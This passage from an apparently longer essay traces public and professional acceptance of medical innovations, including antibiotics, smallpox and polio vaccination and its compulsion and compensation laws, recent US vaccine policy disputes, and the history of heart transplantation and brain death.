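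*chance that a doctor starts this month = F(own traits, colleagues already prescribing, advertising)*

The model estimated the chance that a doctor who had not yet prescribed tetracycline would start. Once it included advertising, the effect of colleagues disappeared. The paper also argued that there had been little reason to expect such an effect, because tetracycline closely resembled antibiotics that doctors already knew, and they did not need a colleague's reassurance to try it.

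The study's description of who adopted early still holds, including the finding that well-connected doctors were quicker, but its data can no longer be taken to show that doctors persuaded one another. The reanalysis does not prove that they never did, since journal advertising reached all four cities at once and its effect is hard to separate from anything else that changed from month to month. Later work suggests that colleagues matter more when a drug is risky or unfamiliar. Raghuram Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Thomas Valente, in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (2011), followed a new treatment for a chronic viral infection and found influence between doctors even after accounting for sales visits.

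Doctors in the 1950s did recommend antibiotics to their patients, but their endorsement was not an independent check on the manufacturers, which had first recommended the drugs to them.

### Overuse and resistance

Many antibiotic prescriptions are still unnecessary. Katherine Fleming-Dutra and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence of Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescriptions Among US Ambulatory Care Visits*, compared the diagnoses recorded at doctors' offices, clinics and emergency departments with treatment guidelines. They estimated that 30 percent of the antibiotics prescribed there in 2010 and 2011 were unnecessary. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has since put the share at at least 28 percent, and English researchers estimated in 2018 that at least a fifth of prescriptions in general practice were inappropriate. In many countries people can also buy antibiotics without a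 prescription. *Drivers of Antibiotic Resistance Transmission in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* reports that these sales make up as much as half of all antibiotic sales worldwide.

Public understanding of antibiotics is poor. In a 2022 European Union survey, only half of respondents knew that antibiotics do not kill viruses. In 2015, the World Health Organization surveyed nearly 10,000 people in 12 countries and found that 64 percent thought antibiotics could treat colds and flu, and 76 percent believed resistance meant that a person's body had become resistant to the drug, the same mistake Mellor made in 1947. Someone who believes this will think that overusing antibiotics mainly affects the person taking them, and that she is safe if she seldom takes them.

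Better information would not end antibiotic overuse, because patients still have an incentive to take the drugs. A patient with a bad cough gains some reassurance and a small chance that the drug will help, and usually risks no more than an upset stomach or a rash. Most of the harm from added resistance falls on other people, later. Even a well-informed patient might take the pills, just as a driver who understands air pollution still drives to work. A 2024 study in *The Lancet* attributed 1.14 million deaths in 2021 to resistant bacterial infections.

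Those deaths are rarely visible as failures of antibiotics, because families cannot trace a resistant infection to the thousands of prescriptions that helped resistant bacteria spread. They have nobody to sue and no particular product to avoid, whereas Phyllis Stevens's family could name the drug, the doctor and the manufacturer.

The doctor's incentives are similar. A patient who is refused an antibiotic and then develops pneumonia may well complain, while one who gets an unnecessary prescription probably will not. Rita Mangione-Smith and colleagues (1999) studied pediatricians treating children whose infections were probably viral. The doctors prescribed an antibiotic 62 percent of the time when they thought a parent wanted one, and 7 percent of the time when they did not. The expectations parents reported in a survey before the visit did not predict whether the doctor prescribed one.

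## The historical record: vaccines

A vaccine is harder to accept than ether or penicillin. Doctors give it to healthy people, often babies, who feel no better afterwards. Parents cannot see the illness it prevents, but if something goes wrong, or seems to, they can blame the injection. Part of the benefit goes to strangers, because a vaccinated child is less likely to infect others. Self-interest, which encourages people to overuse antibiotics, can lead them to skip vaccines, particularly once the disease has become rare. Governments have therefore often made vaccination compulsory, which they did not need to do for anesthesia.

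### Inoculation and Jenner

The first dispute came before vaccines and was over inoculation, which meant putting matter from a smallpox sore into a cut in a healthy person's skin. This usually caused a milder case of the disease and left the person immune. When smallpox reached Boston in 1721, the minister Cotton Mather urged the town's doctors to try it. He had read a report from Constantinople, and Onesimus, an African man he held as a slave, had told him of the practice in Africa. Only Zabdiel Boylston agreed. He began with his own son and two enslaved people in his household. Town officials told him to stop, and someone threw a bomb into Mather's house.

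Several of Boston's leading ministers defended Boylston in print, and his main opponent was a physician, William Douglass. An old history, *Remarks on the Early History of Medicine in America*, says the clergy denounced Boylston from their pulpits. Some may have, but later writers seem to have exaggerated the religious opposition, as with chloroform in childbirth.

Boylston inoculated about 240 people, of whom six died (about 2.5 percent). Among the nearly 6,000 Bostonians who caught smallpox in the ordinary way, about 14 percent died. The comparison strongly favored inoculation, but it left out anyone Boylston's patients had infected. Douglass argued that inoculation had spread the disease through the town. An 1811 article, *On the Contagion of Inoculated Small-Pox*, repeats his evidence that in Boston's previous epidemic, 19 years earlier, smallpox had spread slowly over 10 to 12 months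 and killed fewer than 400 people. This evidence is weak because the town had grown and 19 years of births had added many people without immunity. But inoculated patients could infect others. *On Infection from Inoculated Small Pox*, from the same year, cites a shopkeeper's child whose inoculation in the 1790s led to 17 infections and eight deaths.

Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, removed this objection. In 1796 he inoculated a boy with cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, and found that the boy then resisted smallpox. He published his results in 1798. Cowpox did not spread from person to person as smallpox did, so a vaccinated child put nobody else at risk. Legislatures later banned the older method. *Report on Vaccination* dates Pennsylvania's ban to 1811 and Britain's to 1840. Vaccination still had opponents, including inoculators who stood to lose fees and people disgusted by putting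 matter from a cow into a child. An 1802 cartoon showed patients sprouting small cows from their arms and faces. But large-scale organized resistance came only after governments made vaccination compulsory.

### Compulsion in Britain

The Vaccination Act of 1853 required parents in England and Wales to have their babies vaccinated within a few months of birth or pay a fine of up to £1. Vaccinations rose sharply the next year, then fell back when parents found that no official had the job of prosecuting them. Parliament responded with an 1867 act that let magistrates fine the same parents repeatedly until the child turned 14. An 1871 act then required local boards of guardians, which ran poor relief, to appoint vaccination officers to find parents who had not complied. Parents who refused to pay the fines could lose their furniture or go to prison.

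Many protesters objected to the vaccine itself. Doctors usually took fluid from a blister on one vaccinated child's arm to vaccinate the next, and this occasionally passed on syphilis. Protesters also pointed out that vaccinated adults had died in the epidemic of 1871 and 1872, which killed about 42,000 people in England and Wales. Protection from a single vaccination fades, but the protesters wrongly concluded from these deaths that vaccination was useless. Others thought clean water and drains were the proper defense, or believed that the state had no right to vaccinate a child against the parents' wishes. Class resentment added to the opposition, because repeated fines that were only a nuisance to a rich family were disastrous for a laborer's, and the officials who enforced vaccination worked for the same board that ran the workhouse.

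The protest was strongest in Leicester, a manufacturing town where magistrates had heard thousands of vaccination cases. In March 1885 demonstrators, 100,000 of them by some estimates, marched through the town with a child's coffin and an effigy of Jenner. Leicester's voters then elected guardians who stopped prosecuting. The town relied instead on reporting smallpox cases quickly, isolating patients in hospital and quarantining their households.

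This alternative worked better than its critics had predicted, but it still relied on vaccination. James Glover wrote in *Small-Pox and Vaccination at Leicester* (1894) that the town's first defense was a ring of revaccinated people around each case: the medical officer, the inspectors, the nurses and other members of the patient's household. Glover, a doctor, thought the town lawless, but he got these details from its own health officers. Leicester showed that a town could control outbreaks without vaccinating every infant, but not that vaccination was unnecessary.

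By then enforcement was failing elsewhere too. *Biographical Memoir of Mr. Wm. Tebb*, a sympathetic account of an anti-vaccination campaigner, counts about 120 towns and districts where the laws had stopped working before the government appointed a Royal Commission in 1889. After seven years, the commission concluded that vaccination protected people against smallpox, and it recommended ending repeated penalties and exempting people who honestly objected.

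Parliament largely followed this advice in 1898. The new act introduced the term "conscientious objector" into British health law, according to *Origin of “Conscientious Objection” in Health Care*. A parent could avoid the penalty by satisfying a magistrate, within four months of the child's birth, that he "conscientiously believes" vaccination would harm the child's health. Magistrates varied in how strictly they applied this test. *Annotations* (1901) complained that some gave a certificate to any father who said he understood the risk and would take it, which was not what the law required. The act also promoted vaccine grown in calves, which removed the danger of syphilis, and let doctors vaccinate babies at home.

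### Did compulsion raise uptake or resistance?

Uptake of smallpox vaccination in England was high once vaccination officers were at work in the 1870s. Official returns for the early 1880s left only about one child in 20 unaccounted for. Fear after the epidemic of the early 1870s must explain some of this, but uptake had earlier risen and then fallen under the unenforced act of 1853, which suggests that enforcement mattered.

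Resistance grew as penalties accumulated, and by the mid-1890s the share of children unaccounted for had reached about one in five. The conscience clause did not yet exist, so it cannot have caused this decline in vaccination. *The Government and Vaccination*, a February 1899 editorial, reports that the responsible minister made the same point in Parliament with figures going back to 1885.

Uptake then recovered under the milder law, from about three-fifths of births in 1898 to about three-quarters in 1905, although supporters of compulsion had expected it to fall. (Full uptake would have been below 100 percent, since many babies died before they were due for vaccination.) The safer vaccine, home visits, and a smallpox epidemic in 1901 and 1902 probably helped. The conscience clause may therefore have contributed little to the recovery, but it clearly did not make uptake collapse.

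The next change in the law did reduce uptake. *The Surreptitious Abolition of Compulsory Vaccination* (1907) describes a bill that let a parent sign a declaration in private, for a shilling or so, instead of persuading a magistrate in public. After the bill passed, an October article with the same title called the opponents' views both widely held and the craze of a noisy minority. By the First World War, the share of babies vaccinated had fallen to about half. *The British Attitude Towards Vaccination Laws* (1913) argued that compulsion always creates resistance, and that more and more people will use an easy way around a law once someone points it out.

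These changes suggest that many parents who left their children unvaccinated after 1907 had no deep objection. They would vaccinate if refusing meant a morning in court, but not if it took only a signature. A smaller group refused whatever the penalty, and repeated fines made martyrs of some of them and won them their neighbors' sympathy. The right to refuse therefore reduced the anger of committed objectors but also made it easier for everyone else to opt out.

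American courts have also upheld compulsory vaccination. During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to be vaccinated or pay a $5 fine. Henning Jacobson, a Lutheran pastor who said an earlier vaccination had made him ill, refused to do either. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two, holding that a state may limit individual liberty to protect the public from an epidemic. The court upheld the fine but did not approve vaccination by force. It also suggested that a state could not require vaccination for someone whose health it would seriously endanger. In 1922 the court allowed cities to require vaccination for school, which became the main form of compulsion in America.

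### The Salk trial and the Cutter incident

Parents wanted the first polio vaccine without a law requiring it. Polio paralyzed children every summer, and the image of a child in an iron lung frightened parents well beyond the towns with outbreaks. *‘A matter of commonsense’* describes this fear in Britain. In 1954 researchers tested Jonas Salk's vaccine on American schoolchildren in one of the largest medical trials ever held. In some areas, they vaccinated second graders and compared them with first and third graders. In others, they randomly assigned children to receive the vaccine or a placebo injection, and neither the families nor the doctors knew which each child had received.

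Slightly more than half of the parents in the randomized areas agreed to let their children take part. Among about 200,000 children who received the vaccine there, 33 developed paralytic polio, compared with 115 in a placebo group of almost the same size, a reduction of about 71 percent. The parents had accepted an unproven vaccine, and an even chance of a placebo, mostly because they could see the disease for themselves. Fear of a disease can apparently lead people to accept a vaccine whose benefit nobody can observe.

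Researchers announced the results on April 12, 1955, and the government licensed the vaccine within hours, as *‘Injections-While-You-Dance’* recounts. Less than two weeks later, doctors began reporting paralysis in vaccinated children. Most of the children had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California, and the paralysis often began in the injected arm.

Manufacturers made Salk's polio vaccine by growing poliovirus in monkey kidney cells and killing it with formaldehyde. Salk believed that formaldehyde killed a constant proportion of the remaining virus in each unit of time. If it killed 90 percent in half a day, it would kill 90 percent of the rest in the next half day. A company could then calculate how long to continue the treatment after its tests stopped detecting live virus. In practice, clumps of cell debris shielded some virus from the formaldehyde, so the killing slowed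 down and a few live particles survived. The safety tests used samples too small to detect them reliably. For the 1954 trial, manufacturers had to produce several safe batches in a row. The rules for commercial vaccine dropped this requirement, so a company could discard failed batches without telling the government and sell the next one. Treanor (2006), in *The Cutter Incident*, a review of a book by the pediatrician Paul Offit, also blames several causes, including a process that the manufacturers did not fully understand.

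About 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine within ten days, and about 120,000 of the doses contained live virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that 164 people were severely paralyzed and 10 died, including family members and others who caught polio from vaccinated children. *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports 200 people permanently disabled and also 10 deaths. Idaho usually had about 11 polio cases between April and June. That year it had 88, and investigators linked 84 of them to the vaccine.

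Cutter recalled its vaccine on April 27. In early May the US surgeon general suspended the program while officials inspected every manufacturer. Vaccination resumed in stages within weeks. The government required better filtering to remove clumps, larger test samples, and records of every batch, including those that failed. It also enlarged the laboratory that regulated vaccines and began tracking polio cases nationally.

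Vaccination recovered well enough for reported polio cases to fall from about 29,000 in 1955 to about 5,500 in 1957. Case counts are an indirect measure of vaccination, since polio varied from year to year, but such a large drop would have been unlikely if most parents had not vaccinated their children. In 1959 cases rose again to about 8,400, mostly among people who had not been fully vaccinated. Many were small children in poor neighborhoods, which suggests that access and complacency had become larger problems than memories of Cutter.

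*Vaccine Hesitancy* says that the Cutter incident laid the groundwork for distrust of drug companies, which may be true in the long run. Parents at the time still had reasons to return to the vaccination program. Officials had stopped it quickly and traced the harm to one manufacturer, and polio was still a threat. The British public had read about Cutter too, yet in Coventry's 1957 epidemic the public argument was largely about a vaccine shortage. Young British adults were slower to get vaccinated, even when health officials offered injections at dance halls. Many changed their minds in 1959, after polio killed Jeff Hall, a 29-year-old footballer who had played for England.

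### Lawsuits and the 1986 compensation law

The Cutter incident had a more lasting effect on the law. The family of Anne Gottsdanker, a girl paralyzed by the vaccine, sued Cutter. In 1958 a jury found that the company had not been negligent but still had to pay, because a seller implicitly promises that a polio vaccine will not cause polio. Injured people could therefore win compensation even from a company that had followed the rules, so manufacturers could not protect themselves from lawsuits by being careful.

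This mattered most for the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP), which a 1982 television documentary blamed for brain damage in children. The Supreme Court later described what followed in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Lawsuits against DTP manufacturers rose from nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and its production problems in 1984 led to a shortage. Many scientists doubted that the vaccine had caused most of these injuries, but manufacturers still had to defend themselves against the lawsuits.

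Congress responded in 1986 by creating the no-fault National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains how a claim works. The injured person, or a parent, files a petition against the secretary of health and human services, not the manufacturer. Government medical staff review the records, and Justice Department lawyers represent the secretary. One of eight special masters, who act much like judges, then decides the case unless the two sides settle.

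The petitioner must show, in one of two ways, that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. An official table lists injuries linked to each vaccine and the period in which they should appear. If a case matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused the injury. Otherwise the petitioner must offer a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing. Awards can cover medical costs, lost earnings, and pain and suffering, and the award for a death is $250,000. A tax on each vaccine dose funds the awards, at 75 cents for each disease the dose prevents. The program can pay a petitioner's lawyer even if the petition fails.

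After the judgment, the petitioner must either accept it, which rules out suing the manufacturer, or reject it and go to court. Few court cases can succeed, because the law generally bars claims over unavoidable side effects. A petitioner can also leave the program if there is no decision after 240 days. Cases often take longer than that, with an average of two to three years.

*Data & Statistics* (2026), from HRSA, the federal agency that administers the program, reports 30,096 petitions between 1988 and August 1, 2026. The program had found 13,310 eligible for compensation, dismissed 13,360, and paid out about $5.6 billion, including lawyers' fees. About half of the decided petitions succeeded, but that rate has changed greatly over time. In fiscal years 2011 and 2012, the program dismissed more than 4,300 petitions, most of them from families who believed vaccines had caused their children's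 autism. In fiscal year 2025, it compensated 1,049 and dismissed 258. Most recent claims involve the flu vaccine, and many are for shoulder injuries from the injection itself.

HRSA says the program compensated about one person for every million doses distributed between 2006 and 2024. Its totals, 11,050 people and 5.65 billion doses, give almost two. Both figures are tiny, but neither shows how often vaccines cause harm. About 60 percent of compensated cases end in a settlement in which the government does not agree that the vaccine caused the injury, and some injured people never file.

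Claims that a COVID-19 vaccine caused an injury go to a separate federal program, which is much less generous than the one that covers flu vaccines. By June 2026, the program had received 14,760 claims of all kinds, decided 8,004 and paid 90, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

The 1986 law kept manufacturers in business. Its effect on parents is less certain. Compensation may reassure some, but critics often cite the protection from lawsuits as evidence that vaccines are dangerous, or that companies have no reason to make them safer.

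### The United States in 2025 and 2026

American vaccination rates were falling before the current dispute over federal policy. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that 95.2 percent of kindergartners had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in the 2019–20 school year and 92.5 percent in 2024–25. The usual target for preventing measles outbreaks is about 95 percent. Coverage in some schools and communities is far below the national average.

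Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. In June he dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the outside experts who advise the CDC on who should get which vaccines, and appointed his own. In September the new panel recommended against giving children under four the combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, as Lee (2025) reports in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*. In January 2026 the CDC cut the list of vaccines it recommends for all children, using Denmark as a model.

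The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued. In March a federal judge blocked both the new schedule and Kennedy's appointments to the panel, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026), which is openly hostile to Kennedy. The administration appealed. Techdirt also describes a June executive order in which President Trump again tried to move the country toward Denmark's schedule. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reports on an order that recommended fewer vaccines for most children and urged parents and doctors to space them out.

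By the fall the vaccine advisory system had stopped working. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that a government lawyer told an appeals court in October that the panel could not meet, because the judge who had blocked Kennedy's appointments might block any new members too. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that the appeals judges had doubts about the judge's order, and that one said he could not tell what authority it rested on.

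Measles has meanwhile returned to the United States. The CDC had confirmed 6,943 cases and 12 deaths in 2026 by December 3, compared with 2,289 cases and three deaths in all of 2025. This is the highest annual total since 1991, according to Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026), which also reports that 775 patients were hospitalized and that about 97 percent of the cases were in people who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status was unknown. On November 17 the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the measles elimination status that the United States had held since 2000 (Parkinson, *Measles Update*, 2026).

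Kennedy did not cause all of this. Vaccination coverage had been falling for five years when he took office, and the large Texas outbreak of 2025 had already begun. Most of the children who caught measles in 2026 either were old enough that their parents would have decided whether to vaccinate them before he took office, or lived in communities with a long history of refusal. Coverage among children born since 2025 will show the effect of the policy changes more clearly.

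Trust in the CDC has fallen faster than vaccination has. In polls by KFF, a health research organization, the share of adults who trusted the agency at least a fair amount for vaccine information fell from 63 percent in September 2023 to 50 percent in September 2025. Much of the fall was among Democrats, who had trusted the agency most. People still trusted their own doctors much more than the CDC.

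### When the regulator itself is disputed

In most earlier cases, regulators and doctors broadly agreed in public. After the Cutter incident, parents could take the government's decision to resume vaccination as a sign that the vaccine was safe again. Official decisions are a weaker signal now. Parents who distrust Kennedy may discount a CDC warning about a vaccine, while those who admire him may discount what the agency said before 2025. The same official statement can therefore raise acceptance in one group and lower it in another.

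The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes its own vaccine schedule, separate from the federal one, and groups of states have begun issuing joint recommendations. This protects vaccination where people trust their pediatrician or state government, but it also makes the choice of schedule a matter of political identity. The split may also help researchers distinguish the influence of regulation from that of professional endorsement. If vaccination rates stay steady among families whose doctors reject the federal advice, endorsement is probably the stronger influence.

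Approval by one agency is no longer enough to bring a vaccine into normal use. Stobbe (2026), in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*, describes a new flu vaccine that did well in tests on older adults and won FDA approval, while the CDC's process for advising doctors and the public had stalled.

Compensation for vaccine injuries depends on the same officials. A new childhood vaccine normally enters the compensation program only after the CDC recommends it for routine use, so a stalled recommendation can also delay a family's right to claim. The health secretary can also change the table of injuries presumed to be caused by vaccines, though the change can be challenged in court. The Congressional Research Service notes press speculation that Kennedy might add autism. That would make it easier for thousands of families to claim, but many parents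 would reasonably read it as an official finding that vaccines cause autism, though large studies have not found that they do.

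## The historical record: organ transplantation

Organ transplantation depends on patients being willing to receive an organ and other people being willing to supply one. Patients have seldom been the obstacle, because most are dying and have few alternatives. Donors gain nothing medically, and the family of a dead donor has to trust that doctors first did everything they could to save her.

The first successful kidney transplant, in Boston in 1954, avoided most of these difficulties. The donor and the patient were identical twins, so the patient's immune system did not attack the new kidney, and the donor was a healthy adult who could decide for himself. In the early 1960s, drugs that suppress the immune system let surgeons use kidneys from unrelated people and from the dead. *Living Organ Donation* describes how the early excitement gave way to a shortage of organs. Supply was a much harder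 problem for heart transplants, because a heart could not come from a living donor.

### Barnard and the rush of 1968

Christiaan Barnard transplanted a human heart in Cape Town on December 3, 1967. *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation* (Brink and Hassoulas, 2009) recounts that the donor was Denise Darvall, a young woman with a fatal head injury from a car accident. South Africa had no law on brain death, so Barnard's team switched off her ventilator and waited for her heart to stop before removing it. The patient, Louis Washkansky, recovered well for almost two weeks. When his lungs became cloudy on X-rays, his doctors suspected rejection and increased the drugs suppressing his immune system. He had pneumonia, and he died on the eighteenth day.

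Barnard's second patient, a dentist named Philip Blaiberg, had his operation a month later, went home and lived for 19 months. His recovery was front-page news, and surgeons in many countries hurried to perform their nation's first heart transplant. They did 102 transplants in 1968, 48 in 1969 and 16 in 1970. Of these 166 patients, 55 percent survived a month, 18 percent a year and 11 percent two years.

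According to Masarone, Gravino and colleagues (2025), in *Heart Transplant*, 64 teams in 24 countries did these operations, an average of fewer than three each. The teams that kept practicing did better. At Stanford, 35 percent of the first 20 patients were alive after a year, and four of Barnard's first ten patients in Cape Town lived for more than 18 months. Both teams may also have chosen stronger patients, but the worldwide average clearly understated what an experienced team could do.

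### Who stopped the operations?

Surgeons and hospitals were the first to stop heart transplants. In early 1968 a few eminent American cardiologists called for a moratorium of at least three months, as Time reported, but most transplant surgeons ignored them. The Montreal Heart Institute suspended its program in January 1969, and by that summer surgeons were admitting to a "guarded outlook", according to Fox and Swazey in *Heart Transplant Moratorium*. No American regulator ordered a halt. The FDA approves drugs and devices, but surgeons do not need its permission to try a new operation. Masarone and colleagues say that the American Medical Association recommended a moratorium in 1970. If so, it can have had little effect, because the number of operations had already fallen by more than half.

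Britain did have an official ban, but it also came late. The surgeon Donald Ross carried out the country's first heart transplants in 1968, and his patients soon died, but the government's chief medical officer did not declare a moratorium until 1973 (Park and English, *Follow Your Heart*, 2023). By then colleagues had criticized Ross, a satirical magazine had mocked his team on its cover, and organ donations had fallen sharply. The British public therefore did withdraw some support, by donating fewer organs. Kidney donations fell too, although kidney transplants were working fairly well. Park and English give no figures for this decline, and Terence English is not a neutral witness, since he was the surgeon who later defied the ban.

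There is little sign that patients turned against heart transplants. According to his surgeon, the first Australian recipient insisted on the operation even after hours of warnings about the danger. The retreat from heart transplants resembled the retreat from chloroform in London in the 1850s, when surgeons became cautious faster than their patients did.

### What restarted the field

Four major programs continued through the 1970s, in Cape Town, Stanford, Virginia and Paris. At Stanford, Philip Caves developed a way to pass small forceps through a vein and take samples of heart muscle. Doctors could then look for rejection directly instead of guessing, as Washkansky's doctors had.

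The next advance was cyclosporine, a drug derived from a soil fungus. It suppresses the immune system more narrowly than earlier drugs did, by stopping the activation of T cells, the white blood cells that lead the attack on foreign tissue. Stanford began using it in heart patients in 1980, according to *History of Heart Transplantation*, and the FDA approved it in 1983. Masarone and colleagues report that one-year survival rose from under 50 percent to over 80 percent after cyclosporine was introduced.

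Cyclosporine probably does not explain all of the improvement in survival. The Harvard Crimson's *The Transplant Freeze* reported in 1980 that 65 percent of Stanford's patients were already surviving a year, and nearly all of them must have been operated on before the drug arrived. Better biopsies, patient selection and practice had therefore produced much of the improvement at Stanford, the best center. Cyclosporine may have mattered more at hospitals with less experience.

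By this time the main argument was about money. In 1980 the trustees of Massachusetts General Hospital rejected a plan for six heart transplants a year because the operations would take too much staff time, money and equipment. In Britain, English's first patient died 17 days after a transplant in 1979, but his second, Keith Castle, lived for more than five years. The health department still would not pay, so English relied on charities and a local millionaire. The department agreed to fund the British programs in 1983, after a study it had commissioned found that patients lived longer and better. Surgeons worldwide now perform more than 5,000 heart transplants a year.

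### How brain death became accepted

Hearts and livers deteriorate quickly once blood stops flowing, so surgeons wanted donors whose hearts were still beating. A ventilator can keep oxygen and blood moving in a patient whose brain has permanently stopped working. If that patient is alive, removing her heart kills her and breaks the dead donor rule, which *Neonatal and Pediatric Organ Donation* describes as the requirement that taking organs not cause the donor's death.

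In August 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee under Henry Beecher proposed treating irreversible coma as death. Its criteria included a lack of any response, no breathing without the ventilator, no reflexes and a flat recording of brain waves, and repeat tests at least 24 hours later had to give the same results. The committee justified the change by arguing that hopeless treatment burdened patients, families and hospitals, and that the old definition of death caused controversy over obtaining organs.

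Scholars still argue about which reason mattered more. *Brain-Dead Patients are not Cadavers*, like other critiques, presents the new definition as a means of increasing the supply of organs, while the neurologist Eelco Wijdicks concluded from the committee's documents that transplantation was not the main motive. Beecher had mentioned patients waiting for donors when he proposed the committee, so the need for organs was at least part of the motive.

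The law followed in stages. The Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, a model state law of 1968, let adults donate their organs by signing a card, and every state adopted a version within about five years. The act left the definition of death to doctors, who were soon sued over it. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) describes the case of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who suffered a brain hemorrhage in a fall in Virginia in May 1968. About 20 hours after he reached the hospital, Richard Lower's team removed his heart and kidneys without his family's consent. The family sued for wrongful death and lost in 1972, on the ground that Tucker's brain had already stopped functioning. This was the first time an American court had accepted the loss of brain function as death. The verdict protected surgeons but left the family with no recourse for the removal of his organs without their consent.

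Kansas passed the first statute on brain death in 1970, at the request of a university transplant program. Critics disliked its mention of transplants and its wording, which suggested that there were two kinds of death and that a donor might be considered dead sooner than anyone else. Beecher opposed any statute because he feared that the law would fix a definition while the science was still changing. By 1980 the states had several incompatible definitions, and a patient could be legally dead in one state and alive in another.

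The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law published that year, was a compromise. Under the act, a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Its drafters avoided saying why both count as death, and the medical and legal associations dropped their own proposals and supported it. The act is now law in 37 states.

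Philosophers and doctors have continued the argument the drafters avoided. *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* examines why the failure of one organ should count as the death of the whole organism when the heart still beats and the body is still warm. Robert Veatch, by contrast, argued that permanent loss of consciousness is enough to count as death, even if the patient can breathe. His opponents replied that doctors could not be certain consciousness was gone while part of the brain still worked. James Bernat and two colleagues wanted the law to define all death as brain death and treat a stopped heart only as evidence of it.

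In practice, doctors also cannot reliably test every function of the brain. More families are now contesting the diagnosis in court. Drafters began revising the model law in 2020 but suspended the work indefinitely in 2023 because they could not agree. The medical profession thus endorsed brain death, and lawmakers permitted it, without a settled theory behind it, and many people who live under the law have never accepted the idea.

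### Japan's 30-year gap

Juro Wada performed Japan's first heart transplant in Sapporo on August 8, 1968. The Japan Times (2011) reports that the donor was a 21-year-old student who had drowned, and that the recipient, an 18-year-old with diseased heart valves, lived for 83 days. *Challenges in advanced heart failure care in Japan* explains that critics soon questioned whether the recipient had needed a new heart and whether anyone had properly confirmed that the donor was brain-dead.

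That December, six herbalists filed a complaint accusing Wada of murder and professional negligence. Prosecutors decided in September 1970 that they had too little evidence to indict him, according to NZPA-Reuter's *No Charge Of Murder*. Some later accounts wrongly say he faced a murder charge. Japanese surgeons did not transplant another heart until February 1999.

Many writers blame the Wada scandal. *Cardiac surgeon pioneer*, from the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, where Wada spoke in 1999, says the ethical controversy around him discouraged transplants until the law changed. Others emphasize culture. *Cultural sensitivity in brain death determination* points to Confucian ideas about the family, whose members can still overrule a patient's wish to donate, though it also traces public unease to the Wada case.

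The scandal cannot explain much of the first decade of Japan's pause, because surgeons in most other countries had stopped too. But Japan still did not resume in the 1980s, although its doctors had made some preparations. *Public appraisal of government efforts and participation intent in medico-ethical policymaking* notes that a Japanese medical society published standards for diagnosing brain death in 1974, and that the government approved donor cards in 1977. However, no law said that a brain-dead patient was dead. American surgeons could rely on the verdict in the Tucker case, whereas Japanese prosecutors had dropped the Wada case without settling whether such a patient was dead, so a surgeon who removed a beating heart in Japan in 1985 could have faced the same accusation as Wada.

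Japan's parliament legally recognized brain death as death in 1997, but only for donors who had consented in writing and whose families did not object. For everyone else, death still meant that the heart had stopped. A revision that took effect in 2010 let families consent when the patient had left no instructions. *Japanese Perception of Organ Donation and Implications for New Medical Technologies* reports that 5 of 76 deceased donors in 2000 were brain-dead, compared with 68 of 77 in 2020.

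The law seems to have been a larger obstacle to heart transplants than families' views of brain death, because the 2010 change would have made little difference if most Japanese families had found brain death unacceptable. The memory of Wada probably helped make legislators slow to change the law, though. The 2010 change affected how people donated more than the total number of donors, which barely moved, at least up to 2020, when the pandemic may have reduced it. Surgeons performed 115 heart transplants in 2023, but 861 people were waiting for a heart in January 2024, and the average wait was over four years (Kotani, 2025, *Barriers and solutions for introducing donation after circulatory death (DCD) in Japan*).

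### Rules meant to keep donors' trust

Wada's reputation suffered because people suspected that his wish for a heart to transplant had influenced the decision to declare the donor dead. In 1968 the Harvard committee, a British government conference and the World Medical Association all recommended that transplant surgeons take no part in determining death. The American donation law of the same year also barred the doctor who determined death from taking part in the transplant.

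This separation was harder to achieve in practice. After Australia's first heart transplant, in October 1968, the surgeon Harry Windsor told reporters that he had nothing to do with the donor. In other interviews he said that he was nearby when the donor's heart unexpectedly stopped, and that he cut open the man's chest and struck the heart to restart it while a separate team certified the death.

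The US Congress added two more safeguards in 1984, after a Virginia doctor proposed a business brokering kidneys from living sellers. It made buying and selling organs a crime and set up a national network to allocate them under public rules. In the American Society of Transplant Surgeons' *General population survey results*, only about a third of respondents said they understood how allocation works. Public rules can still protect trust if they let outsiders catch violations, although exposing violations can also damage trust, as Germany's allocation scandal and the removals from US donor registries since 2024 suggest.

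HRSA's *2025 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Practices* found that 93 percent of the 10,008 American adults surveyed supported organ donation, but only 53 percent had signed up as donors. Almost half of those who had not signed up still wanted doctors to use their organs after death. Of the reasons given for not registering, 30 percent concerned the person's own health, 21 percent a need for more information, and 16 percent a fear that doctors would not treat a registered donor who was seriously ill. Separating the treatment and transplant teams is meant to remove that fear.

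Opinion on payment has changed more than opinion on donation. In 1993, 12 percent of Americans said payment to the family would make donation more likely, and by 2025 about 40 percent did. The ban on payment, which Congress adopted partly to protect trust, may now have less public support.

### Do opt-out laws produce more donors?

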